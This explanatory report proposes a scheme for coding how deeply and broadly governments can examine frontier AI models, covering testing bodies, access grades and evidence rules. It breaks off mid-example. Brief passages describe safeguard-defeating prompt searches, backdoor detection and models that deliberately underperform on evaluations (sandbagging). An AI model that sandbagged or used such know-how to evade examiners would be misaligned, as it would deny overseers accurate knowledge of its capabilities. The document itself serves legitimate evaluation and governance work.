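# Scoring Government Access to Frontier AI Models: Coding Schemes for Depth and Breadth

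## What government access means and why it is scored

Government access to frontier AI models is the access public bodies have to the most capable AI systems, and to information about them, in order to examine those systems. Officials want to know what a model can do, whether it could help someone write malware or make a pathogen, and whether its developer's precautions hold. Several governments now examine models before they go on sale, but on very different terms, and the usual label, "pre-deployment testing", obscures most of the differences.

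In the United States, a testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates models under written agreements with developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A month later, President Trump added a second channel through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.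 Which models qualify depends on a classified threshold.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. It has no legal power to make a company share one and relies on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out. In September 2026 that goodwill ran into an obstacle: the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days. Even in ordinary times the institute can be short of time. It had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note. (How far into the model its staff could look during that week is a separate question.)

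Both governments test models before release, and neither relies on a power to demand them. But one has written agreements with companies in its own country and a classified track, and it has turned out to have a say in whether the other gets access at all.

### What there is to examine

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, though the term has no fixed boundary. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Its training data is the text, images and other material it learned from. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text they write while working towards an answer.

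Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer trained it to refuse. Others are separate programs, often called classifiers, that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A helpful-only model is a version trained without the released model's refusals and other safety behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, an examiner can only send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the internals, so the examiner can watch the model's internal activity as it works and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the examiner chooses.

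The grade matters because a test run with too little access can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose an examiner asks the public version of a model for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal. The examiner still doesn't know whether the model could have carried out the attack, and someone who later gets around the safeguards will find out first. Charnock and colleagues call missing a capability in this way a false negative. A helpful-only model removes much of the problem even though the examiner is still only sending queries, so it can matter a great deal which version the developer provides. Access to the model's internals helps further, because it lets the examiner attack the model more effectively than queries alone would.

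Giving evaluators this access creates risks for the developer. Evaluators who see a model's output probabilities can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and a malicious evaluator with a helpful-only model has a capable assistant that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with technical controls and precautions already used in other industries. They may well be right, but the risks are still a reason to read a high access score as a description of how much access a government has, not as a rating of how good the arrangement is.

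### The bodies that do the examining

The American centre is a single body that has had three names. As the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST described at the time as the first of their kind. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is now to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity,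 biosecurity and chemical weapons. Other agencies handle classified assessment of cyber capabilities under the 2026 order, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the deciding role.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), established in November 2023, is a research and testing body with no regulatory role. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a statutory role. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

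The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names ten members of an international network of government testing bodies, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The members compare evaluation methods and have written guidance together. But a shared method is of limited use to a member that cannot get access to the model, and nobody keeps comparable records of who can access which models.

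### What a coding scheme is for

A coding scheme consists of questions to ask about every case, a closed set of answers to each, and written rules for choosing between them. Two people who read the same agreement separately should arrive at the same codes. Intercoder reliability measures how closely their codes match, beyond what chance would produce. Political scientists have long turned constitutions and elections into data this way. Readers can then compare a record for 2024 with one for 2026, or a British record with an American one, and see what differs.

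Headline counts do not show how deeply models were examined. Forty evaluations could be forty deep examinations or forty afternoons of queries. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had, by 31 October 2026, completed a filing that Chinese rules require of many such services. The notice does not describe how anyone examined the models behind those services, so it is evidence of wide coverage but says almost nothing about depth.

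The main thing to track is whether a government's ability to examine models is growing or shrinking. Some changes are easy to see, such as a legislature repealing a testing law after a public debate. But much of the access described so far depends on consent, which can shrink through lawful steps that few people notice.

The September episode, which newspapers covered, is an example of AISI's access changing while its legal position stayed the same. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) recounts that the companies raised no objection and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

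Other steps would be much harder to notice. Under Trump's order, the director of the NSA decides which models meet a classified threshold, and raising it would take models out of the programme without changing any public document. There is no report that this has happened, but an outsider could not tell if it had. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official both sets the standard and rules on who meets it, with no outside check. Outsiders also could not spot an amendment to the voluntary framework that goes with the order. Officials finalised it in August 2026 and had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

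Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The move might improve coordination or weaken the testing centre, but it would not change any right of access, so a record of only laws and agreements would miss this staffing change.

Access can also grow quietly. The agreements of May 2026 brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI without any new statute. A scoring scheme should therefore record gains in access as well as losses.

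### Three distinctions

Access rights are what rules and agreements entitle evaluators to, and access practice is what evaluators actually receive. One is not a reliable guide to the other. AISI's access fell in September 2026, but its rights did not change, because it had almost no right to access in the first place. In the United States, NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but this describes practice and does not show that any agreement requires it. The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, so a developer that grants four days still complies. Rights and practice therefore need separate codes, and using evidence about one to fill a gap in the other is a mistake.

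Government access also differs from the access of private evaluators, although the two can look alike. Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a government can test in classified settings, pass its findings to agencies that can act on them, and legislate if companies stop cooperating. It can also lose access because another government objects. A rule that gives private evaluators access to models gives officials no information until someone sends them the results. For instance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. The Code leaves that word vague, as Charnock and colleagues complain, but no reading of it determines what the AI Office itself may see.

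Access to examine a model is easily confused with access to use it, and this confusion is probably the one most likely to inflate a score. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the US cyberdefence agency CISA obtained full access in June 2026 to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Such access may not be deep, because an agency that defends networks can run a model every day without learning how it behaves once the safeguards are off. The executive order deals with the two kinds of access separately. One section covers getting advanced models to agencies, rural hospitals and community banks as defensive tools, and another covers assessing what the models can do. CISA has a part in both, so a coder has to look at the purpose of the access as well as the recipient. Someone who uses a model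 a great deal will learn something about it, but the scheme counts access as examination only where the terms make examination a purpose.

### The codes

No published index appears to score government access alone. The closest tools were designed for broader purposes. Charnock and colleagues built their taxonomy for external evaluators in general, and the existing codebooks for AI law cover legislation of every kind. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) distinguish the parts of a model, the ways of interacting with them and the groups that may do so. They also observe that research has concentrated on public access and neglected governments and safety institutes.

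The scheme in the table below is a new proposal that draws on this work. It adapts its grades of information and its cutoff at 20 business days from the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues. It also adds an authority code and codes right and practice separately.

| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access (for each kind) | none | partial | full | – | – |
| Information (for each kind) | none | minimal | substantial | comprehensive | – |
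| Timing | only after release | less than 20 business days before release | at least 20 business days before release | before internal use or throughout development | – |
| Authority | none | case-by-case consent | standing written agreement | legal power to demand | legal power backed by penalties |

Each set of codes describes an access regime, which is the laws, agreements and practices under which one government body examines the models of one or more developers on a given date. The coder also records the recipient and the secrecy terms. The model access codes record depth, which is how far into the model an examiner can go. Breadth is how many kinds of information, models, developers and risks the access covers. A regime can be high on one and low on the other.

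The top grade for timing exists because a model's release is no longer the obvious starting point. Companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. In its October 2026 post, the AI Security Institute warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A government body that first sees a model four weeks before launch may have missed months of internal use.

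Every code can also take the value U, for unknown, which coders must not confuse with 0. A 0 means that someone completed a search and confirmed that no such right or practice existed, while U means that nobody has established whether it does. AISI's lack of a power to compel developers is therefore coded 0, and the unpublished parts of the American framework are coded U. Coding those unpublished parts as 0 would give an agency with deep secret access the same score as an agency with none.

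The codes only put answers in order, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3, and a legal power may not make up for a missing helpful-only model. Kembery and colleagues raise a similar problem when they warn that talk of a "spectrum" of access can suggest that its usefulness rises in a straight line across quite different parts of a model. Any total therefore needs an aggregation rule, a formula for combining codes, and the choice of rule must be justified.

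Coding legal authority and practice separately can capture an episode like the 17 days in 2026. AISI's code for legal authority would stay the same, while its practice codes for the models concerned would drop and then recover. The record would show this only if someone coded access during the episode, so a coder who updated it every January would miss the change.

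## What counts as one record and what counts as evidence

A coder first has to decide whether each code describes a country, a legal document, one provision in that document, or something narrower. This choice determines which differences the data can show and how many records there are. For example, the policy archive behind *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) has 947 records if each document counts as one, or 7,893 if each segment does.

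### Choosing the unit

A country is probably the worst unit for a record, although it is the most obvious. A single code for the United States would have to combine the testing centre's written agreements with the NSA's classified process. Activity that has nothing to do with access can also raise a country's total. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found 44 provisions on general-purpose AI in British instruments, twelve of them binding. All twelve come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on a company that provides a general-purpose model.

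A legal document (an "instrument", in the jargon) is a better unit. But one instrument can do several unrelated things, as Executive Order 14409 does. These are the provisions that bear on access to models:

| Provision | Who has to act | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | Homeland Security, through CISA | help for agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities in using advanced models |
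| 3(a) | several agencies, with the NSA's director deciding | a classified test and a threshold, but no model |
| 3(b)(ii) | agencies design a framework; developers choose whether to join | access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| 3(b)(iii) | agencies design a framework; developers choose whether to join | a say in which partners get early access |
| 3(c) | nobody | no new authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance |

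A coder who codes the order provision by provision sees that every duty in Section 3 falls on an agency and none on a developer, so the authority code for this text cannot go above 2, a standing written agreement. The coder also sees that 3(b)(ii) does not specify the kind of access, which could mean a week of queries or a copy of the weights. A coder who treats the order as one unit would record an enacted executive order on testing frontier models. That record would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that American developers must submit their models.

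Summaries of whole instruments can omit the access clause. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the page for the order in the online policy archive AGORA, opens with a machine-written summary that covers cyber defence, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and classified benchmarking, but omits the clause under which developers may give the government their models. Someone who coded from the summary would miss the provision that matters most here. The page carries a warning that no editor has reviewed the summary, and it includes the full text underneath.

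Provisions are still not quite the right unit for recording access, because one clause can apply to five developers who behave differently, and practice can change while every provision stays the same, as happened to the UK's AI Security Institute in September.

Each record in the scheme therefore covers only one recipient, one developer, one kind of access, and one period during which the terms stayed the same. Together, all of a recipient's records for a given date describe its access regime.

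The codebook sets the kinds of access, regardless of how lawyers divided the text, so an agreement does not produce more records just because it is wordy. Schwab and colleagues made one record per section of each instrument, and they acknowledge that their counts therefore show where the text is dense rather than where the obligations are strong.

Coding at this level of detail produces many records. A testing centre that has agreements with five developers and is coded for ten kinds of access needs fifty records, and many of them will contain little except U. The extra records seem worthwhile because anyone can merge fine records into coarse ones later, but splitting a coarse record requires going back to the sources.

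### What the existing trackers record

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, has documented more than 16,000 policy changes since 2021, using official sources and a two-step review. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes the tracker's units as interventions and the events in each intervention's history, from proposal to removal. This event log is worth copying because government access to models also changes through dated events.

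The classification is less helpful for access. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) lists the testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 as a single intervention with the status "adopted", so three developers share one record. It labels the policy instrument a "testing requirement", although no company had to sign the agreements, and it has no fields for depth, timing or authority. A companion page, Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), mentions testing both before and after release and models with reduced or removed safeguards, but only in running text, where these details can't be sorted or counted.

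AGORA is more than an instrument tracker because it comes close to coding by provision. It held just over 330 instruments when Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Its main table has one row per document, but according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators divide most documents into segments and decide which of 77 codes apply to each. They consider only text with practical effect, and a second annotator reviews the result.

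Three of its rules would still cause trouble for a record of access:

- Each code is either true or false, so a code can mark that a segment concerns testing but not how deep the testing goes.
- Annotators tag a segment on its own, without following cross-references or definitions. In the 2026 order, the access clause depends on a separate clause to settle which models it covers.
- The archive leaves out laws of general application. A regulator with a general power to demand company documents may be able to use it on an AI developer, and the statute need not mention AI.

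Projects that build on the archive sometimes return to coding whole documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scores more than 1,000 documents from 1 to 3 on how extensively each covers a given risk or sector. Good coverage requires clear and specific references and several sentences of description. This is a sensible way to measure attention, but it would measure access poorly because the access clause in the 2026 order is part of one sentence.

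### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

The closest precedent for coding by provision is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. They examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, for provisions in four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same list of search terms everywhere.

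Each document they found went through an eight-step test:

1. Confirm the jurisdiction.
2. Check whether the document defines general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI. If it does, it counts as relevant.
3. Check whether it is a national strategy, action plan or white paper. These skip the next step.
4. Look for at least one passage that directs an identified actor to do something.
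5. Look for provisions in the four areas that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI. A document without a definition can still qualify here.
6. Discard documents that have expired or that their issuers have withdrawn or wholly replaced.
7. Classify the legal form, from hard law down to non-binding text.
8. Record the decision.

This left 101 instruments. The researchers then copied each relevant provision word for word, in the original language and in English, and coded it using closed lists of values. Copying the text is tedious, but it lets a later coder check a code or recode the passage when the definitions change, as they did over the codebook's fourteen major versions. Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the source. Outside experts then reviewed the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and by checking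 written reports for the other seventeen.

Of the 587 records, 382 describe an existing provision and 205 are confirmed absences. The researchers recorded an absence only after they had examined every class of source for the jurisdiction and an outside expert had seen the results without pointing to a missing instrument. If they could not finish the search, they entered "coverage uncertain". South Africa has no provisions in any of the four areas, and because of this procedure, that counts as a finding rather than missing data. The researchers note that a better-resourced search might still overturn an absence.

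The 205 recorded absences cannot be one for each empty combination of jurisdiction and area, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, or 92 with the three subnational units in the study. Incident reporting alone has 78 absences, although only ten jurisdictions lack a reporting duty of their own. The coders appear to have logged absences for each instrument, while the written rule describes a finding about a jurisdiction. This does not undermine the idea of recording absences, but a scheme that does so has to define the unit for an absence as strictly as it does for everything else.

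The study's main result is that 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Binding provisions are rarer for evaluation, at six of 136. Only two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but of these bodies only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

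That last finding affects how to read an authority code, which records whether a body can obtain access. A body could have the weights of every model on the market and no power to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues code each body's enforcement powers in a separate field, and the access scheme should do the same in its description of the recipient.

The study also leaves out much of government access. Its sample omits the United States and China. The authors exclude voluntary industry commitments because the companies that issue them have no mandate to govern. They also exclude defence and national security, where rules are often unpublished and nobody can tell a secret rule from a missing one. They code what instruments require rather than what happens in practice. In Japan, where no instrument in the sample is hard law, an expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance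 to mean "obey". The authors say their method could not have caught this without the interview.

### Rules of evidence

The access scheme can adopt the study's rules on verbatim copying and confirmed absence almost unchanged. But it has to accept news reports as sources, which the study does not, because there is little public record of the 17 days in September outside the press. It also has to cover national security, which the study leaves out, because that is the stated purpose of the American testing agreements. The rules below are a new proposal built around those two differences.

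| | Evidence of a right | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Best | the enacted or signed text | matching accounts from recipient and developer, or an audit |
| Acceptable | an official description by a party to the agreement | an account from only one of them |
| Acceptable with a flag | – | a press report |
| Lead only | trackers, summaries, commentary | trackers, summaries, commentary |

A press report cannot support a code for a right unless the outlet publishes the text that grants it. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements is acceptable evidence but not the best, because one party's description may leave out an awkward condition. Each source keeps its own entry. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) similarly attaches supporting documents to each of 1,260 policy instruments and records each document's publisher. It also compared its records of American legislation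 with official bill data and found that 14 of the 558 bills with AI in their titles had become law. Without checking a bill's status, a coder could easily enter a pending bill as a right.

A record starts on the day its terms took effect and ends on the last day before they changed. If the start date is not public, the coder uses the date of signing or announcement and notes which. For example, MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were announced in August 2024. In May 2026 NIST disclosed that these partnerships "have been renegotiated", without giving a date. The coder therefore enters the end date of the 2024 record as a range, from August 2024 to 5 May 2026. Leaving the record open would apply the old terms to 2026, and closing it on the day of NIST's announcement would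 invent a date. Every record also includes the date it was last checked.

Each record has separate columns for a government's right to access and its access in practice, each with its own code and source. The practice entry also includes its own dates and the model's name, because an agreement may run for years while the evidence of practice comes from two weeks with one model.

A coder may enter 0 if someone in a position to know has stated that the access does not exist. Without such a statement, the coder needs a confirmed absence, with a log of the places searched, the terms used, the dates and the person who checked the result. Otherwise, the coder enters U for unknown.

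A search can be complete only if the documents that would contain the right are public. A coder can therefore check the statutes and establish that no law lets an institute demand a model's weights, but cannot rule out that a developer has promised them in a confidential agreement. The terms of the American framework are coded U because the framework is unpublished.

It helps to note why a code is U, because the next coder can follow up on "nobody has looked", while "not public" will remain until somebody publishes the document. In codes for practice, a source's silence almost never justifies a 0. For example, if a developer's report on a new model says that evaluators sent queries but doesn't mention a helpful-only version, the evaluators may or may not have had one.

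### One record, field by field

Suppose that a fictional Ruritanian Model Testing Office signs an agreement with an equally fictional developer, Quillon Labs. The main text is public and an annex is secret. Clause 4 obliges Quillon to supply a helpful-only version of each new flagship model, for cybersecurity tests, at least ten business days before release. In June 2026 Quillon hands over such a version of its model Q-3. Both sides later publish accounts of the tests, which covered biology as well as hacking. The record for this kind of access looks like this:

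| Field | Entry | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Ruritanian Model Testing Office; cannot act on its findings | founding decree |
| Developer | Quillon Labs | agreement |
| Kind of access | helpful-only model | codebook list |
| Start | 2 March 2026 | date the agreement took effect |
| End | 30 September 2026 | last day before an amendment |
| Models, right | each new flagship model | clause 4, copied in full |
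| Models, practice | Q-3, from 12 June 2026 | both published accounts |
| Model access, right | 1 (partial) | clause 4 allows only cybersecurity tests |
| Model access, practice | 2 (full) | both accounts describe tests without limits on subject |
| Timing, right | 1 | clause 4 promises ten business days |
| Timing, practice | 1 | twelve business days before release on 30 June |
| Authority | 2 (standing written agreement) | agreement, plus a confirmed absence of any legal power to demand |
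| Secrecy | main text public, annex secret | agreement |
| Last checked | 15 October 2026 | coder's log |

The Office received more than the agreement promised, so a single column would have either understated what it received or overstated what it was promised. The authority entry depends on a search of the Ruritanian statutes as well as on the agreement, because a coder who had read only the agreement could not rule out a code of 3.

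A second record, for access to Q-3's weights, would be coded U for both right and practice. The main text doesn't mention weights, though the annex might, and neither account of the tests covers access to them.

On 1 October the parties delete clause 4. The coder closes the first record and opens another. The right should now be coded U, not 0, because the secret annex may contain the same promise. In November the Office's director testifies to a parliamentary committee that the annex deals only with fees and staffing. The coder can then change the U to 0, effective from 1 October, and cite the testimony. The practice column remains U until there is evidence of what Quillon hands over, or refuses to hand over, for its next model.

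## Access to the model, from queries to weights

The Ruritanian record covered one kind of model access, a helpful-only model. The scheme has nine kinds, each with its own record and its own code of 0, 1 or 2. They run roughly from shallow to deep, and much of the trouble with the published taxonomies comes from applying that order too strictly.

### Asking the model questions

Querying is the shallowest kind of access. Examiners usually query a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of prompts automatically. Queries can show that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a test network, examiners don't need deeper access to prove that it can. The developer reveals little, since customers get much the same access.

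Query access can still be poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes evaluators who ran into very low rate limits, updates that invalidated results halfway through a test, and developers who swapped in a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. Such swaps leave examiners with only partial access, because they don't know which model answered.

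Classifiers block many dangerous requests, so the model never answers them. An examiner who can switch the classifiers off learns what the model itself would say, and can run the same prompts with and without them to measure how much protection they add. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided part of this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, both companies gave the British and American testing bodies several versions of their classifiers, along with the scores the classifiers assigned. The risk for the developer is that the examiner ends up with a list of prompts that get through, which an attacker could use.

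Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A helpful-only version removes those too, so testing it shows what someone who had defeated every safeguard would get. NIST's phrase "reduced or removed" could describe switched-off classifiers, a helpful-only model or both, so a coder cannot tell which of the two records to fill in.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A series of checkpoints lets an examiner find out when a capability appeared, or whether the model already tended to refuse requests before safety training. Leaked checkpoints would tell competitors something about how the developer trains its models, and early ones may have no safety training. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final launch candidates, according to a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that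 grades AI companies on safety. The review also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested "an early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That alone should count as query access to a model slightly different from the one customers got, not as checkpoint access.

Reasoning traces help an examiner distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). They may also contain dangerous reasoning that does not appear in the final answer. Developers have a commercial reason to guard the traces, because a rival could train a model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that pilots tend to be limited, for instance with companies sharing fixed examples rather than the trace for each query.

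### Looking inside and making changes

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. An examiner who reads only the text sees just the one token drawn from those probabilities at each step. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of giving the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question. The chance that the answer never appears in 100 queries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, and the examiner would need roughly 300 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An examiner with access to the probabilities would see the 1 percent on the first query. The calculation is less simple for long answers, but access to probabilities still reduces the number of samples an examiner needs. By sharing the probabilities, the developer risks revealing the model's size and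 architecture.

An examiner can fine-tune a model to learn what someone else could turn it into. A model that refuses or fails at a task may do it after a little extra training, so fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. This matters most where customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights. The examiner may choose only the training data, or also the loss function, the formula that defines error during training. Either way, the examiner builds up datasets and techniques for bringing out harmful behaviour, which would help someone misuse the model if they leaked.

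Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning an input into an output. Gradients measure how a small change to the inputs or weights would change the result. With both, an examiner can look for signs that a model is withholding information, search efficiently for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the model's behavior. An examiner who can also alter activations can test cause and effect. For example, if switching off a component stops the model from refusing requests, that component helped produce the refusals. This access also makes reverse engineering easier. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered parts of a model and, in some settings, its weights.

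An examiner who holds a copy of the weights can do most of this without asking, and the developer cannot watch the tests, change the model halfway through or withdraw it. The weights do not include earlier checkpoints or classifiers that the developer runs as separate programs, so the examiner may still be unable to test half of the product's safeguards. Giving out the weights is the most dangerous kind of access for the developer, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and whoever has it can run it without safeguards.

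### What earns a 1 or a 2

The thresholds below are a new proposal.

| Kind of access | 1 (partial) | 2 (full) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | tight quotas, or doubt about which version answers | enough automated queries for the planned tests, to a fixed version |
| Safeguards off | some classifiers off, or all merely relaxed | the examiner can switch every classifier on and off |
| Helpful-only model | refusals reduced but not removed | a version without refusal training |
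| Training checkpoints | one or a few that the developer chose | a series from before and after safety training |
| Reasoning traces | summaries or selected examples | the raw trace for every query |
| Output probabilities | only for the tokens produced, or the few likeliest | for any token |
| Fine-tuning | the examiner's own data, with the developer's method or a filter on the data | unfiltered data and a choice of method |
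| Activations and gradients | some layers, or viewing only | all layers, with the ability to change activations |
| Weights | the examiner runs programs on them in a setting the developer controls | the examiner holds a copy on its own computers |

A limit on subject matter reduces any code to 1, as in the Ruritanian record.

An examiner with a 2 for weights also gets a 2 for reasoning traces, probabilities, fine-tuning and activations, unless the terms forbid those uses. A 2 for checkpoints or classifiers does not follow automatically. The scheme has no separate row for control over sampling, such as how random the replies are, because an examiner who sees the full probabilities can apply a different sampling rule without the developer's help.

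A testing office that downloads a model with published weights scores 2 for weights in practice but may score 0 for authority, since it needed no permission and has no power over any developer. Both codes are correct, although the combination looks strange. The office can examine this model as deeply as it likes but has no right to see the developer's next one.

### How others have divided up access

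The oldest and most detailed list considered here is in Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). It sets out nineteen forms of access in five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying them, and a "meta" category that includes training data and snapshots. To learn what access researchers needed, Bucknall and Trager counted the forms used in published studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that basic sampling, preferably after fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations of the time but might not be enough for future models. They do not claim that each form of access includes the ones listed before it. The list has no entry for reasoning traces or for switching off classifiers.

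Most of the 2026 work builds instead on Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which classified access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. It also named "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation and other material about the model.

Charnock and colleagues extend this approach with three access levels. Each level combines model access with information and time, and includes everything in the level below.

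| Level | Model access added at this level | Standard in the EU Code it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, classifiers on or off | "best practice" |
| AL2 | unfiltered fine-tuning, control of sampling, output probabilities, classifier responses | "state of the art" |
| AL3 | activations, gradients and logits in full, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the classifiers themselves | "more innovative" |

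They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and cite precedents, such as OpenAI once letting outsiders fine-tune on their own data and see output probabilities. They have no precedent for AL3, since as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

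In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use the same colour labels as Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. Their access table puts reasoning traces under grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them under black-box access. They class helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning as "outside the box", along with source code and company documents, and describe this category as separate from the other three. The paper also classifies reasoning traces inconsistently. In its description of the lightest kind of audit, traces and logits come with "black-box API access", but an appendix that lists types of access puts the traces among the model's internals. Knowing that an auditor had black-box access in this paper's sense therefore doesn't tell a reader whether the auditor saw any reasoning.

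The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the highest level of technical access they had given an outside evaluator. These are the 2025 answers:

| Company | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | helpful-only or base model |
| xAI | helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai | helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind | queries with safety filters disabled |

The review has no information on Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Its entry for Anthropic describes API access but does not place it on the same scale.

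The survey shows that access in practice stopped well short of the model's internals, but it is much less useful for coding individual governments' access. OpenAI's answer covers nine outside evaluators, including the American and British testing bodies, and the helpful-only model may have gone to only one of the nine. Z.ai worked with an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but its answer does not establish what the academy received. In both cases, the practice code for a helpful-only model stays at U until there is evidence about the particular recipient.

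The EU's list is more ambitious. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, as the European Commission explains. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the signatories promise outside evaluators "adequate access", with these examples:

- activations
- gradients
- logits
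- chains of thought
- the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations

That list omits fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code mentions it elsewhere as an example of a method for bringing out a model's full capabilities. The list's items are only examples, so a company that withholds gradients has not necessarily broken its promise. This is why Charnock and colleagues can treat queries and the rest of AL1 as the minimum even though the list includes activations.

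### One package, coded nine ways

Suppose Quillon Labs signs a new agreement with the Ruritanian Office for its next model, Q-4, this time without a secret annex. The agreement lets the Office send unlimited queries to a fixed version, switch off every classifier, read the raw reasoning traces, and fine-tune Q-4 on any data it chooses through Quillon's own training service, but allows no other access.

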